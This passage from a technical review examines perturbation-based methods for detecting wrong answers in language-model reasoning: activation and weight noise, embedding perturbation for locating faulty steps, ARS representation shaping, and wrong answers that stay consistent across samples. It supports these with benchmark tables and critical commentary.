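Liu and colleagues tested whether raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, could replace adding noise. Without noise, raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 brought no further improvement, but adding noise at 0.8 did, so noise seems to have a benefit that a higher temperature doesn't. The main results may still overstate this benefit, because in them Liu and colleagues tuned α for each model and dataset on questions with known answers but kept the temperature at 0.5.

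They didn't compare answer entropy with token probabilities on GSM8K, but they tested several scores with and without noise on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Noise raised AUROC there by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Predictive entropy, which uses the token probabilities of the sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.793 without noise, while semantic entropy reached only 0.772 with noise, so the choice of score mattered more than the noise on these questions.

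Adding the noise causes no noticeable delay, but the detector has to generate K full answers, as self-consistency does. The user must also be able to change the model's activations during generation. Every answer starts from the question alone, so all K traces share one score. The method can therefore flag a question on which the model is unreliable, but it can't distinguish a good trace from a bad one for the same question.

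### Noise in the weights

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the weights and can score a single trace. The model writes the trace with its original weights. Two perturbed copies then process the same text and calculate the probability of every possible token at each position. The copies don't write new answers, so the score depends only on their probabilities along the existing trace.

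For a weight matrix W₀, the perturbed version is:

W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The matrix ε contains random numbers with standard deviation σ. U′ contains the eight directions in which W₀ has the strongest effect on its output, found by singular value decomposition. The change is "low-rank" because it is confined to these eight directions. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but the noise therefore takes only 32,768 random numbers.

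TokUR adds noise to the query and key matrices in the attention layers, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The noise therefore changes how much each reasoning step draws on the steps it depends on.

At each position, TokUR calculates three kinds of uncertainty from the copies' probabilities:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average of the copies' probabilities.
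- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the copies' separate entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part. It measures how much the copies disagree.

Suppose one copy gives "6" a probability of 0.9 and "4" a probability of 0.1, and the other copy gives the reverse. The average probability is 0.5 for each digit, so total uncertainty is 0.69. Each copy alone has an entropy of 0.33, which leaves an epistemic uncertainty of 0.37. If both copies had given 0.5 to each digit, total uncertainty would again be 0.69, but with no disagreement between the copies, epistemic uncertainty would be 0.

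TokUR then adds up the values for all T tokens in the trace:

U = Σₜ uₜ, for t = 1 to T

The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B with one answer per question. The first four scores are averages over the tokens of the trace, and the last three are sums.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.722 | 0.554 |
| Average token entropy | 0.740 | 0.580 |
| Self-certainty | 0.806 | 0.764 |
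| DeepConf | 0.833 | 0.719 |
| TokUR, total | 0.810 | 0.825 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.783 | 0.829 |
| Summed log-probability, no noise | 0.800 | 0.814 |

TokUR does far better than average log-probability or entropy on MATH-500, but summing the ordinary log-probabilities, with no added noise, comes within 1.5 points of it (last row).

The reason is that a sum grows with every token, and long solutions are more often wrong, perhaps because hard problems need more steps. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, ranking answers from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.763 without using any probabilities. TokUR's total uncertainty scored 0.806 when summed over tokens but only 0.571 when averaged. High self-certainty is meant to indicate a correct answer, so summing it made long traces look reliable and lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.238.

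Epistemic uncertainty best measures what the noise adds, because it would be 0 if the copies were identical, whereas the other two measures would equal the ordinary token entropy. Averaged per token, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.616 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, compared with 0.554 for average log-probability. On GSM8K, it did worse than average log-probability (0.660 against 0.690). The noise thus adds some information on harder problems, but much less than the main comparison suggests.

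Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the score can choose between answers to the same question, averaging it per token so that length would not dominate. They kept the top-scoring tenth of 16 traces per MATH-500 problem, or one or two traces. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 52.4% with epistemic uncertainty, 50.9% with average log-probability and 48.6% with a single greedy answer. Noise helped a little here too, though the 1.5-point difference in accuracy between the two scores is about the size of the variation between repeated draws.

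TokUR needs access to the model's weights and has to run extra passes through the network for its perturbed copies. Zhang and colleagues list the extra computation as an obstacle to real-time use, along with the high variance of their estimates.

### Noise in the embeddings

In *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect Intermediate-Step Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use noise to find the faulty step in the reasoning, which a score for the whole trace can't identify. After the model has written a complete response, they slightly change the embeddings of all the tokens in the question and the response. They then run the same text through the network again and measure how much each token's probability shifts.

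A language model calculates each token's probability only from the tokens before it, so one rerun gives a shifted probability for every token. The detector doesn't have to test the tokens one by one.

The method has two versions. The first adds random noise Δ with standard deviation σ to the embeddings H, repeats this 20 times and calculates the variance of each token's log-probability:

score(xₜ) = Var[log P(xₜ | H + Δ)]

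The second, called adversarial, looks for a change that does damage. It calculates how the total log-probability of the response depends on each number in the embeddings, and moves every number by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the total:

Ĥ = H − α · sign(∇ Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | H))

The score is how far each token's log-probability falls:

score(xₜ) = log P(xₜ | H) − log P(xₜ | Ĥ)

In one MATH problem, Llama-3.1-8B had to factor 216,000 into primes and wrote 2⁴ × 3³ × 5³, which equals 54,000. The correct answer is 2⁶ × 3³ × 5³, since 216,000 is 60³ and 60 is 2² × 3 × 5.

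The least probable token in the response was not the wrong exponent but the word "we" at the start of a sentence. Many words could have stood there, so each had a low probability, and a detector that flags improbable tokens would have pointed to the wrong place. The perturbation score instead peaked at the "4". The following numbers are invented, but they show how the two scores can disagree:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | −log P before | Fall in log P |
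|---|---|---|---|---|
| "we" | 0.10 | 0.095 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| "4" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The small perturbation hardly affected how natural "we" was as an opening. The "4" was initially more probable than "we", but it depended on a calculation from the earlier text, and the perturbation moved half of its probability to other tokens.

Wen and colleagues explain this with a "rival" token. Probabilities add up to 1, so if a small change to the embeddings makes the written token less likely, at least one other token must become more likely. They show that, for small noise, the random score is approximately σ² times the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the token's log-probability changes with the embeddings. If the rival is not much less likely than the written token, a steep gradient means a small change would be enough to make the rival more likely. This can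 also happen when the gradient is shallow, because the rival's probability can rise quickly while the written token's barely changes.

To test the method, Wen and colleagues collected 300 wrong responses to MATH problems from each of four models. GPT-5.2 marked the first wrong step in each response, and agreed with human judgement in about 91% of the cases they checked. A score succeeded if at least one of the three tokens it ranked highest was in that step. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each score succeeded.

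| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | OpenMath2-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 37 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Token entropy | 38 | 35 | 30 | 32 |
| Gap to the best alternative | 37 | 38 | 27 | 42 |
| TokUR | 41 | 41 | 29 | 36 |
| Embeddings, random | 48 | 43 | 35 | 50 |
| Embeddings, adversarial | 54 | 50 | 40 | 46 |

Both versions beat every other score on all four models. They also beat token probability and entropy on logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The evidence for larger models is more limited, with about 60 wrong responses per model. The adversarial version succeeded in 47% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 32% for token probability, but its lead for Qwen2.5-32B was only three percentage points.

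Even so, the best score missed the wrong step in about half of the responses. The table also lacks a baseline for random guessing, which could be fairly high. If the wrong step made up a tenth of the text, three tokens chosen at random would include at least one of its tokens 27% of the time.

The method is fast because the model doesn't generate any new text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adversarial version added about 0.28 seconds per response and the random version about 0.90 seconds. Both need a model that accepts altered embeddings. The adversarial version also has to calculate gradients, which took about 3 GB of extra memory.

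### A faulty step and a wrong answer

The locating test included only responses with wrong final answers, but a detector is used on answers that may be right or wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested how well each score separates right from wrong answers on algebra problems from MATH. The table shows AUROC. CCP is a token-probability score that discounts uncertainty about wording.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
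|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.784 | 0.873 | 0.798 |
| TokUR | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.898 |
| Embeddings, random | 0.733 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| Embeddings, adversarial | 0.754 | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| Self-consistency | 0.910 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

Self-consistency was best on all three models, and embedding perturbation didn't consistently beat CCP. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the signal being sparse. Once the model has written 2⁴, it can continue confidently from that mistake, so one or two sensitive tokens have to be detected among a whole response of stable ones.

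Agreement between samples, by contrast, is worse at locating the first error. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that samples several responses and checks whether each sentence recurs in them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sentence it ranked as most uncertain was the first wrong one in 20% of cases, compared with 35% for the adversarial score. Traces drift further apart after they diverge, so later sentences look more uncertain than the one where the error happened. Self-consistency could be used to flag an answer, and embedding perturbation to suggest which step to check first.

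Sensitive tokens also occur in correct reasoning. In one response, the model correctly simplified −4 − 6/7 to −34/7, but the score flagged the "34". When Wen and colleagues had the model rewrite the step, it went wrong 60% of the time, usually by writing 32 instead. In a test of wrong-answer detection, this flag would count as a false alarm, even though the model got the step wrong more often than right.

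Other flags are unrelated to mistakes. In one response from Qwen2.5-7B, the word "what" scored high after "let's summarize", where several continuations would have been equally good. The same response wrongly listed the second-oldest of five vehicles as the second newest, but that error scored lower than "what".

Perturbation can miss errors that rest on a strong association. When a model falsely wrote that the Australian politician Billy Snedden was born in Melbourne, the claim stayed stable under perturbation. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model links "Australian politician" and "Melbourne" so strongly that small changes to the context don't weaken the connection. On a test of factual claims in biographies, the two embedding scores had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.67, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the method that samples several responses.

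### How much noise to add

As with other perturbations, the noise can be too weak or too strong to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the best setting differs between models. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues chose a maximum noise level of 0.03 for Mistral-7B and 0.09 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The right amount of noise also depends on where it is added, because every later layer processes the disturbance further. For Llama-2-7B-chat on a set of commonsense questions, the best maximum was 0.05 in the upper layers and 0.01 in the middle or lower layers. Liu and colleagues used 0.005 when they added noise to all layers at once.

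Independent noise in different layers partly averages away, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Reusing the same ε in every layer avoids this. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, shared noise gave an AUROC of 0.827, independent noise 0.802 and no noise 0.765. Bounded Gaussian noise gave almost the same results as uniform noise with the same mean and variance. But switching off a random 1% of the outputs in the upper layers reduced accuracy on the commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%, whereas added noise didn't reduce it.

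TokUR's performance depends on the strength of the noise, σ. Zhang and colleagues found that when the noise was very weak, epistemic uncertainty was no better than log-probability. When σ rose above about 0.2, all three uncertainties increased sharply and AUROC fell, so they chose 0.1. Wen and colleagues tried several values when they compared TokUR with their own method. They found that 0.001, a hundredth of the value Zhang and colleagues chose, worked best for the different task of locating faulty steps.

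Embedding perturbation should be less sensitive to the exact amount of noise. As long as the noise is small, doubling σ multiplies every token's random score by about four, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking should change only when the noise is so weak that rounding errors hide its effect, or so strong that the approximation fails. In Wen and colleagues' tests on logic problems, results stayed similar for values of σ near their chosen setting. However, the paper gives the default σ as 0.0001 in one place and 0.001 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment will need to check which is correct.

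Tuning also requires questions with known answers, which a user may not have for a new kind of problem. One remedy is to set the noise to the same fraction of the activations' typical size for every dataset. Liu and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-3B, with noise of up to 0.3 times that size. AUROC on GSM8K was 0.799, so a single setting kept a little over half of the gain from tuning separately for each dataset.

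### Closed models

None of the three methods works through an ordinary commercial interface, which returns text and at most some token probabilities. The companies that run closed models could apply these methods internally. Their customers can instead sample several answers or reword the question.

A customer who can see a closed model's full chain of thought could also run it through an open model and perturb the open model instead. The scores would then measure the open model's uncertainty about each token, and a weaker model may have high uncertainty at steps where the original model had little.

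## Training a detector on answers that change under noise

Each noise-based method so far has to rerun the model for every answer it checks. Answer-agreement Representation Shaping (ARS) does the reruns in advance. Zhang, Guo and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*. They add noise while a model answers a set of training questions, record which answers change, and train one small extra layer on the results. The finished detector scores a new answer from a single trace, without adding noise or rerunning the model.

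A hidden state is the list of activations at one token in one layer. ARS uses two of them. The first, h, comes from the last token of the chain, just before the model starts its answer. The second, u, comes from the last token of the answer. By then the model has processed the question, the chain and the answer, so u can carry information about all three.

Training examples come from five steps:

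1. The model writes a chain and an answer a, always taking the most probable token.
2. ARS adds Gaussian noise δ to the state at the end of the chain, giving h̃ = h + δ.
3. The model answers again from h̃, with the chain unchanged, which gives a new answer ã.
4. The same model judges whether ã means the same as a.
5. ARS records the hidden state ũ at the end of the new answer and files it as agreeing or disagreeing.

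Steps 2 to 5 run six times for each trace, with new noise each time.

In the method's equations, h feeds directly into the final calculation of token probabilities, so the noise can directly change only the first token of the answer. The model then continues from that token as usual. The published examples fit this reading. With strong noise, Qwen3-8B began its answer to a question about chilli peppers in Chinese, but it still named the same part of the pepper.

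### What the extra layer learns

The extra layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, so that z = Wu. For Qwen3-8B, z has 512 numbers. The language model itself stays fixed, and training adjusts only W to reduce this contrastive loss:

L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here z is the vector for the original answer, z⁺ is the vector for one agreeing answer chosen at random, and each z⁻ is the vector for a disagreeing answer. The function sim is cosine similarity, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the agreeing answer if answers closer to the original are more likely to be picked. The loss is low when the agreeing answer is much closer to the original than any disagreeing one.

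A single linear layer can achieve this by shrinking the directions that reflect wording and stretching those that reflect the answer. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for wording and the second for the answer. The original answer has the state (3, 1), an agreeing answer in different words has (−3, 1), and a disagreeing answer in similar words has (3, −1). The similarity to the original is −0.8 for the agreeing answer and 0.8 for the disagreeing one, so the states group by wording. If the layer multiplies the first number by 0.1, the similarities become 0.83 and −0.83. With τ = 0.5, the loss falls from 3.24 to 0.03.

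Under this formula, the layer learns only from traces where some of the six new answers agree with the original and others disagree. If all six agree, there is no z⁻, so the fraction equals 1 and the loss is 0 whatever W is. If all six disagree, there is no z⁺ to compare. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many traces had mixed answers. Such traces may be uncommon in mathematics, where a finished chain usually contains its result and the model only has to copy it.

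The layer also can't add information to the hidden state. Any linear score w·z equals (Wᵀw)·u, which is a linear score of the original state. Shaping can only make a useful direction easier for a detector to find, which helps most when there are few training examples.

### The gain with the same detector

After training, a second detector turns z into a score. Zhang and colleagues tried four existing ones, each with and without the extra layer:

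- Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction that separates paired hidden states with opposite meanings, such as a statement and its denial. In its original form it needs no correctness labels.
- A supervised probe is a small neural network trained on traces already marked right or wrong.
- HaloScope guesses labels from the main directions in which the hidden states vary, then trains a classifier on the guesses.
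- EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers spread, so it still needs repeated sampling.

The table shows AUROC without and with the ARS layer. "DeepSeek" is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model.

| Detector | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.580 → 0.904 | 0.556 → 0.787 | 0.533 → 0.747 | 0.544 → 0.864 |
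| Supervised probe | 0.779 → 0.899 | 0.670 → 0.782 | 0.726 → 0.776 | 0.689 → 0.800 |
| HaloScope | 0.662 → 0.775 | 0.598 → 0.668 | 0.552 → 0.586 | 0.638 → 0.733 |
| EigenScore | 0.634 → 0.635 | 0.814 → 0.835 | 0.530 → 0.560 | 0.759 → 0.795 |

Every score rose, and CCS gained the most, going from near chance to roughly matching or beating the supervised probe in three of the four columns. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, CCS scored 0.577 when the hidden states were shortened by a random projection and 0.615 when they were shortened by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, so shortening the hidden states does not explain the gain.

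On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, EigenScore without shaping scored higher than either CCS or the probe with shaping. Sampling several answers was still the better option there for a user who had enough compute.

All these figures are pooled AUROCs with one answer per question, so a detector can do well by recognising hard questions. Zhang and colleagues don't measure whether ARS can tell a right trace from a wrong one for the same question.

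### Training with and without correctness labels

ARS with CCS is the version that uses no correctness labels. The labels that train W mark only whether two answers agree, and CCS is meant to find its direction without information about which answers are right. ARS with the supervised probe uses the same kind of layer but needs correctness labels for the probe.

The label-free version still depends on labels indirectly. Zhang and colleagues chose τ, the noise level, the number of training passes and other settings on 100 validation questions, and choosing by AUROC requires knowing which of those answers are right. These settings strongly affect the results. On TruthfulQA, ARS with CCS scored 0.866 at τ = 0.1 but 0.640 at τ = 0.5, below CCS without shaping (0.669). Halving the batch size, the number of traces used for each update, from 128 to 64 lowered the score to 0.694.

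The best settings also differed between detectors. The supervised probe scored 0.837 at τ = 0.5 but only 0.736 at τ = 0.1, where CCS did best, so training one layer and using it for both detectors would not reproduce both headline results. In the tests of τ, batch size and number of training passes, the published setting was best for all four detectors on the test questions. Settings chosen on 100 other questions would probably miss the best value at least occasionally, so the headline figures may be somewhat optimistic.

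The paper's appendix is also ambiguous about CCS. It describes training on "positive–negative" pairs with binary cross-entropy, which needs a target for each example, but does not define "positive". If "positive" meant correct, this version would not be label-free. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) instead describe CCS with a consistency loss, which needs no labels. ARS still improved on plain CCS in their experiments.

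Labels also help set the threshold. On TruthfulQA, the label-free version had a higher AUROC than the supervised version (0.866 against 0.837) but classified fewer answers correctly (66.5% against 77.6%). This would happen if the label-free version ranked answers well but its cut-off was badly placed.

### Stability and the error bound

Zhang and colleagues define the stability score of an answer as the probability that it survives the noise:

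α = Pr over δ [ã agrees with a]

This is the answer stability s from earlier, in a form that doesn't depend on the number of reruns. ARS never calculates α for a new answer. Instead, z is meant to indicate whether α would be high or low.

They support this with a bound on the error rate of a supervised probe. In its full form it has three terms:

error rate ≤ e_α + B(1 − η) + ε

- η is the probability that an agreeing answer lies at least as close to the original as a disagreeing one after shaping. Training is meant to push it towards 1.
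- B is a constant that is larger when many answers have values of α near the threshold. It can't be less than 1.
- ε is the error from using a small probe instead of an ideal function of z.
- e_α is the lowest error rate that any threshold on α could achieve.

The main text gives a shorter version of the bound, with only e_α and the shaping term, which shows that the guarantee is useful only if stability predicts correctness. Suppose someone knew α exactly for 100 answers, and the best threshold still accepted 8 wrong ones and rejected 10 right ones. Then e_α would be 0.18, and even with perfect shaping, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 18%. A probe trained on labels could still do better than the bound, because it can learn signs of error unrelated to stability. The bound does not cover the label-free version.

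To check the condition, Zhang and colleagues classified Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers as right or wrong by how consistent they were under noise. The classification was correct 80.7% of the time, which they take as evidence that e_α can be small. But this figure means little without the model's own accuracy. A threshold of 0 accepts every answer, so its classification accuracy equals the model's accuracy, and the best threshold must do at least as well. If 80.7% came from the best threshold, Qwen3-8B got at most 80.7% of these questions right. That would be low, since the slightly larger Qwen3-14B solved 93% of the GSM8K questions in the FACT-E experiments. If Qwen3-8B did nearly as well, accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using stability.

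The proof also gives shaping less support than the formula suggests. One step relies on the claim that when η is high, some function can recover α from z alone. In practice, two different traces almost never produce exactly the same z, so such a function exists even when η is low. If two traces with different α did share the same z, no function could be right for both, even with η = 1. A small probe may still be unable to learn the function from a limited number of examples. The proof includes this difficulty in ε, which it doesn't estimate. The paper doesn't compare the detector's scores with measured values of α on new traces, which would be a more direct test.

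### Why the noise goes at the end of the chain

Zhang and colleagues apply the noise after the chain is complete but before the model begins its answer. In the middle of the chain, the answer may not be settled, and a small disturbance can change the remaining reasoning in many ways. The new answer may then differ for reasons unrelated to how well the original was supported. Once the model has begun its answer, the words already written restrict the rest, and noise tends to change only the phrasing.

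In experiments on TruthfulQA, adding noise at the end of the chain gave the best AUROC of the positions tested. Spreading the noise over the last 1% or 2% of the chain's tokens lowered the AUROC with CCS from 0.866 to 0.817 or 0.833. The best noise level had a standard deviation of 1.75. Weaker noise produced too few informative disagreements, while stronger noise produced answers so unlike the original, sometimes in another language, that the layer could separate them too easily.

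The choice also limits which errors the training signal can reflect. Prefix consistency discards the last quarter of a chain, so the model has to redo some of its reasoning. ARS keeps the whole chain, so a miscalculation halfway through is still there when the model answers again. The noise therefore tests how firmly the finished chain leads to its answer, not whether the model would reason the same way twice.

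Zhang and colleagues also tried producing the changed answers by deleting or masking between 10% and 90% of the chain's tokens, and reported the best proportion. The table shows AUROC for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, with the unshaped results for comparison.

| Source of the changed answers | CCS | Supervised probe | HaloScope | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.578 | 0.558 |
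| Deleting tokens | 0.753 | 0.734 | 0.655 | 0.614 |
| Masking tokens | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.634 | 0.538 |
| "Paraphrasing" | 0.505 | 0.494 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Noise at the end of the chain | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.710 | 0.738 |

Noise was clearly the best source of training answers on these questions. Deleting or masking tokens helped some detectors and hurt others. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for mathematics.

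The row labeled "paraphrasing" does not test harmless rewording. The published prompt is for a "subtly misleading version" of the text with two or three incorrect or irrelevant additions. The result is also surprisingly bad, since CCS scored 0.684 on the same questions even with a random projection. Training on the misleading chains seems to have removed useful information from the hidden states.

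### Transfer to other questions

To test whether the detector needs new training for each kind of question, Zhang and colleagues trained the layer on one dataset and used it on another, with a supervised probe. A layer trained on GSM8K scored 0.878 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, close to the 0.916 of a layer trained on TriviaQA itself. They conclude that the signal ARS learns is largely independent of the dataset.

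The unshaped results weaken that conclusion. A probe with no ARS layer at all scored 0.866 on TriviaQA, so the transferred layer added only about one point. (This assumes that the probe was retrained on TriviaQA, as the description of the experiment suggests.)

### How reliable the MATH-500 results are

Zhang and colleagues set aside a quarter of each dataset for testing. This gave them about 1,870 test questions from the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, but only 125 from MATH-500. If 25 of those 125 answers were wrong, an AUROC near 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The 23-point gain for CCS with Qwen3-8B is too large to be due to chance, but the 7-point gain for HaloScope could easily be due to chance.

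CCS also improved on a second random split, from 0.517 to 0.794. But the supervised probe without shaping scored 0.577 on this split and 0.670 on the first, so scores can differ by about nine points between splits even when the method is the same.

Fang and colleagues, whose paper shares its senior author with the ARS paper, later reran the released ARS code on MATH-500 together with 60 AIME problems. They averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows AUROC for CCS without and with ARS.

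| | Original paper, 500 problems | Rerun, 560 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.556 → 0.787 | 0.633 → 0.770 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.544 → 0.864 | 0.636 → 0.722 |

ARS helped again, but the gains shrank from 23 to 14 points and from 32 to 9. The added AIME problems and different prompts may account for some of the decrease.

The supervised probes were also much stronger in the rerun. An unshaped probe scored about 0.81 on these problems for Qwen3-8B and 0.77 for the DeepSeek model, higher than label-free ARS in both cases. On GSM8K, Fang and colleagues' unshaped probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.875. In the original paper, the scores were 0.779 without shaping and 0.899 with ARS. Fang and colleagues trained their probe with different settings, including heavier regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples. Part of the supervised version's original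 gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

Another source of doubt is that a language model, Qwen3-32B, decided which answers were correct. Zhang and colleagues gave it instructions written for factual questions. In one example from those instructions, "124k" and "115k" both count as correct when the reference answer is "120k". The same tolerance in mathematics would count wrong answers as correct. Exact matching would have been safer for many of these problems.

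Changing how answers were marked had little effect on ARS's score in one set of experiments but a large effect in another. For the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, ARS scored between 0.810 and 0.880 across four marking methods. In the rerun by Fang and colleagues, it scored 0.655 when a DeepSeek model marked the mathematics answers and 0.848 when they were marked with BLEURT, which measures how similar two texts are. BLEURT is a poor way to check whether two numbers are equal, so the higher score may not be more accurate.

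### Access to the model

ARS needs access to the model's hidden states for both training and scoring. Training involves changing a hidden state and letting the model continue from it, while scoring involves reading the hidden state at the end of each answer. Anyone who runs the model can do this scoring quickly. Once the answers existed, scoring the whole TruthfulQA test set with CCS took about 0.02 seconds. But customers of a closed model who receive only text can't use ARS.

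Fang and colleagues tested a workaround for their method, which removes unhelpful steps from a chain before a detector scores it. They ran the chain through a separate open model, used that model's internal states to choose which steps to remove, and had the original model rate its confidence given the shortened chain. This improved error detection on all four of their benchmarks. They did not try the workaround with ARS, where the noise would test the open model instead of the one that wrote the answer.

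## Wrong answers that stay stable

A detector that relies on answer stability accepts any wrong answer that keeps coming back. Suppose a shirt costs $80, and a shop raises the price by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. The right answer is $75, because 80 × 1.25 = 100 and 100 × 0.75 = 75. A model could get this wrong in two ways:

- Slip: it works out 80 × 1.25 as 105 and answers $78.75.
- False rule: it assumes that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out, and answers $80.

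After the slip, five fresh samples might give $75, $75, $78, $75 and $75. None matches $78.75, so stability is 0 and the detector flags the answer. A model that relies on the false rule might answer $80 all five times, so stability is 1 and the detector accepts the wrong answer.

Most perturbations would not help detect the false rule. If the detector deletes the end of the chain, the model applies the same rule again. If it hides the original price and supplies the answer, the rule leads from the answer of $80 back to the original price of $80, just as repeating the misreading recovered the hidden numbers in the example of Dana's pay. A little noise is also unlikely to change a step to which the model gives nearly all the probability.

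A slip can also become stable if the detector keeps the text that contains it. If it keeps the 105, for example, a model that doesn't recheck that number will return to $78.75 every time, whereas a fresh sample starts without it. In tests by Iwase and colleagues, 14% to 62% of wrong answers returned, depending on the model and benchmark. Some of these may therefore contain slips that resampling would have caught.

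### Errors on which every fresh sample agrees

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines stable errors precisely. A model answers a question once by greedy decoding, then 15 more times by random sampling. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, and an inconsistent error if at least one differs. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TriviaQA, so the results are not about mathematics.

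For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.8820 on inconsistent errors but only 0.4608 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. The second figure follows almost entirely from the definition, because unanimous samples have the lowest possible entropy. A self-consistent error can therefore never have higher entropy than a right answer and can only tie with right answers that are also unanimous, which limits AUROC to 0.5. A score of 0.4608 would mean that about 92% of the right answers were unanimous.

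All four types of detector in the study struggled with self-consistent errors, even those that don't compare samples. When a model makes the same mistake every time, there are apparently few other signs that its answer is wrong.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or more. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but checking its answers for agreement would miss 50% of its errors, compared with 25% for the small model.

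*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Participants in a university course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1 agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On AIME, which has no answer options, average agreement was only 46%, so high agreement was less misleading.

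Majority voting can reduce the chance of a right answer when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Bahuguna (2026) found in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* that it did so on 56.6% of the GPQA problems for a small Qwen model and 65.7% for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose by three or four points because the gains on the other problems were larger.

### Adding a second model's hidden states

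Tan and colleagues found that different models often make different self-consistent errors, with an overlap of only 9.6% in their comparison. Their cross-model probe therefore combines an ordinary supervised probe with evidence from the hidden states of a second model, the verifier, to produce one score.

In the shirt problem, the first model's hidden states may look the same for $80 as for a right answer. A verifier without the false rule may process "$80" differently from an answer it would have given, and a trained probe can detect the difference without the verifier having to write its own solution.

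In one reported comparison, the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.7917 to 0.8659, which reduces the number of pairs in which a wrong answer ranks above a right one by about a third. The method needs training answers marked right or wrong and access to both models' internal states. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only text and checks whether the first model's answers agree with a second model's.

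### How often two wrong answers coincide

Tan and colleagues' definition is all or nothing, since a single different sample makes an error inconsistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used a graded measure, the collision index. It is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random from the samples, are identical:

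C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a, and the sum runs over all wrong answers. Suppose eight samples for the shirt problem give the correct answer, $75, twice, $80 four times, and $78.75 and $70 once each. Six samples are wrong, so C = (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. C would be 1 if all six gave $80, and 0 if they all gave different answers.

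The index covers only wrong answers, so it differs from answer stability. In the example, a quarter of the traces are right, so if new samples followed the same pattern, each would repeat a randomly chosen wrong answer with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

Althoubi used the index to test whether long reasoning makes errors more alike. The test ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each with its reasoning mode on and off, which doesn't change the weights. Ordinary comparisons between reasoning models and other models can't settle the question, because the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi drew eight traces per problem in each mode, with the same prompt and sampling settings. With the mode off, the models still wrote out some steps, but their chains were much shorter.

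The table shows the collision index and the percentage of problems the model got mostly wrong (at most three of eight traces right). Each cell gives the value with reasoning off, then on. AMC has 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten options.

| | Collision, 8B | Collision, 32B | Mostly wrong (%), 8B | Mostly wrong (%), 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
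| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.4 → 3.4 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 79.8 → 17.0 | 78.7 → 13.9 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 30.5 → 6.0 | 31.4 → 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 47.0 → 33.9 | 38.8 → 27.3 |
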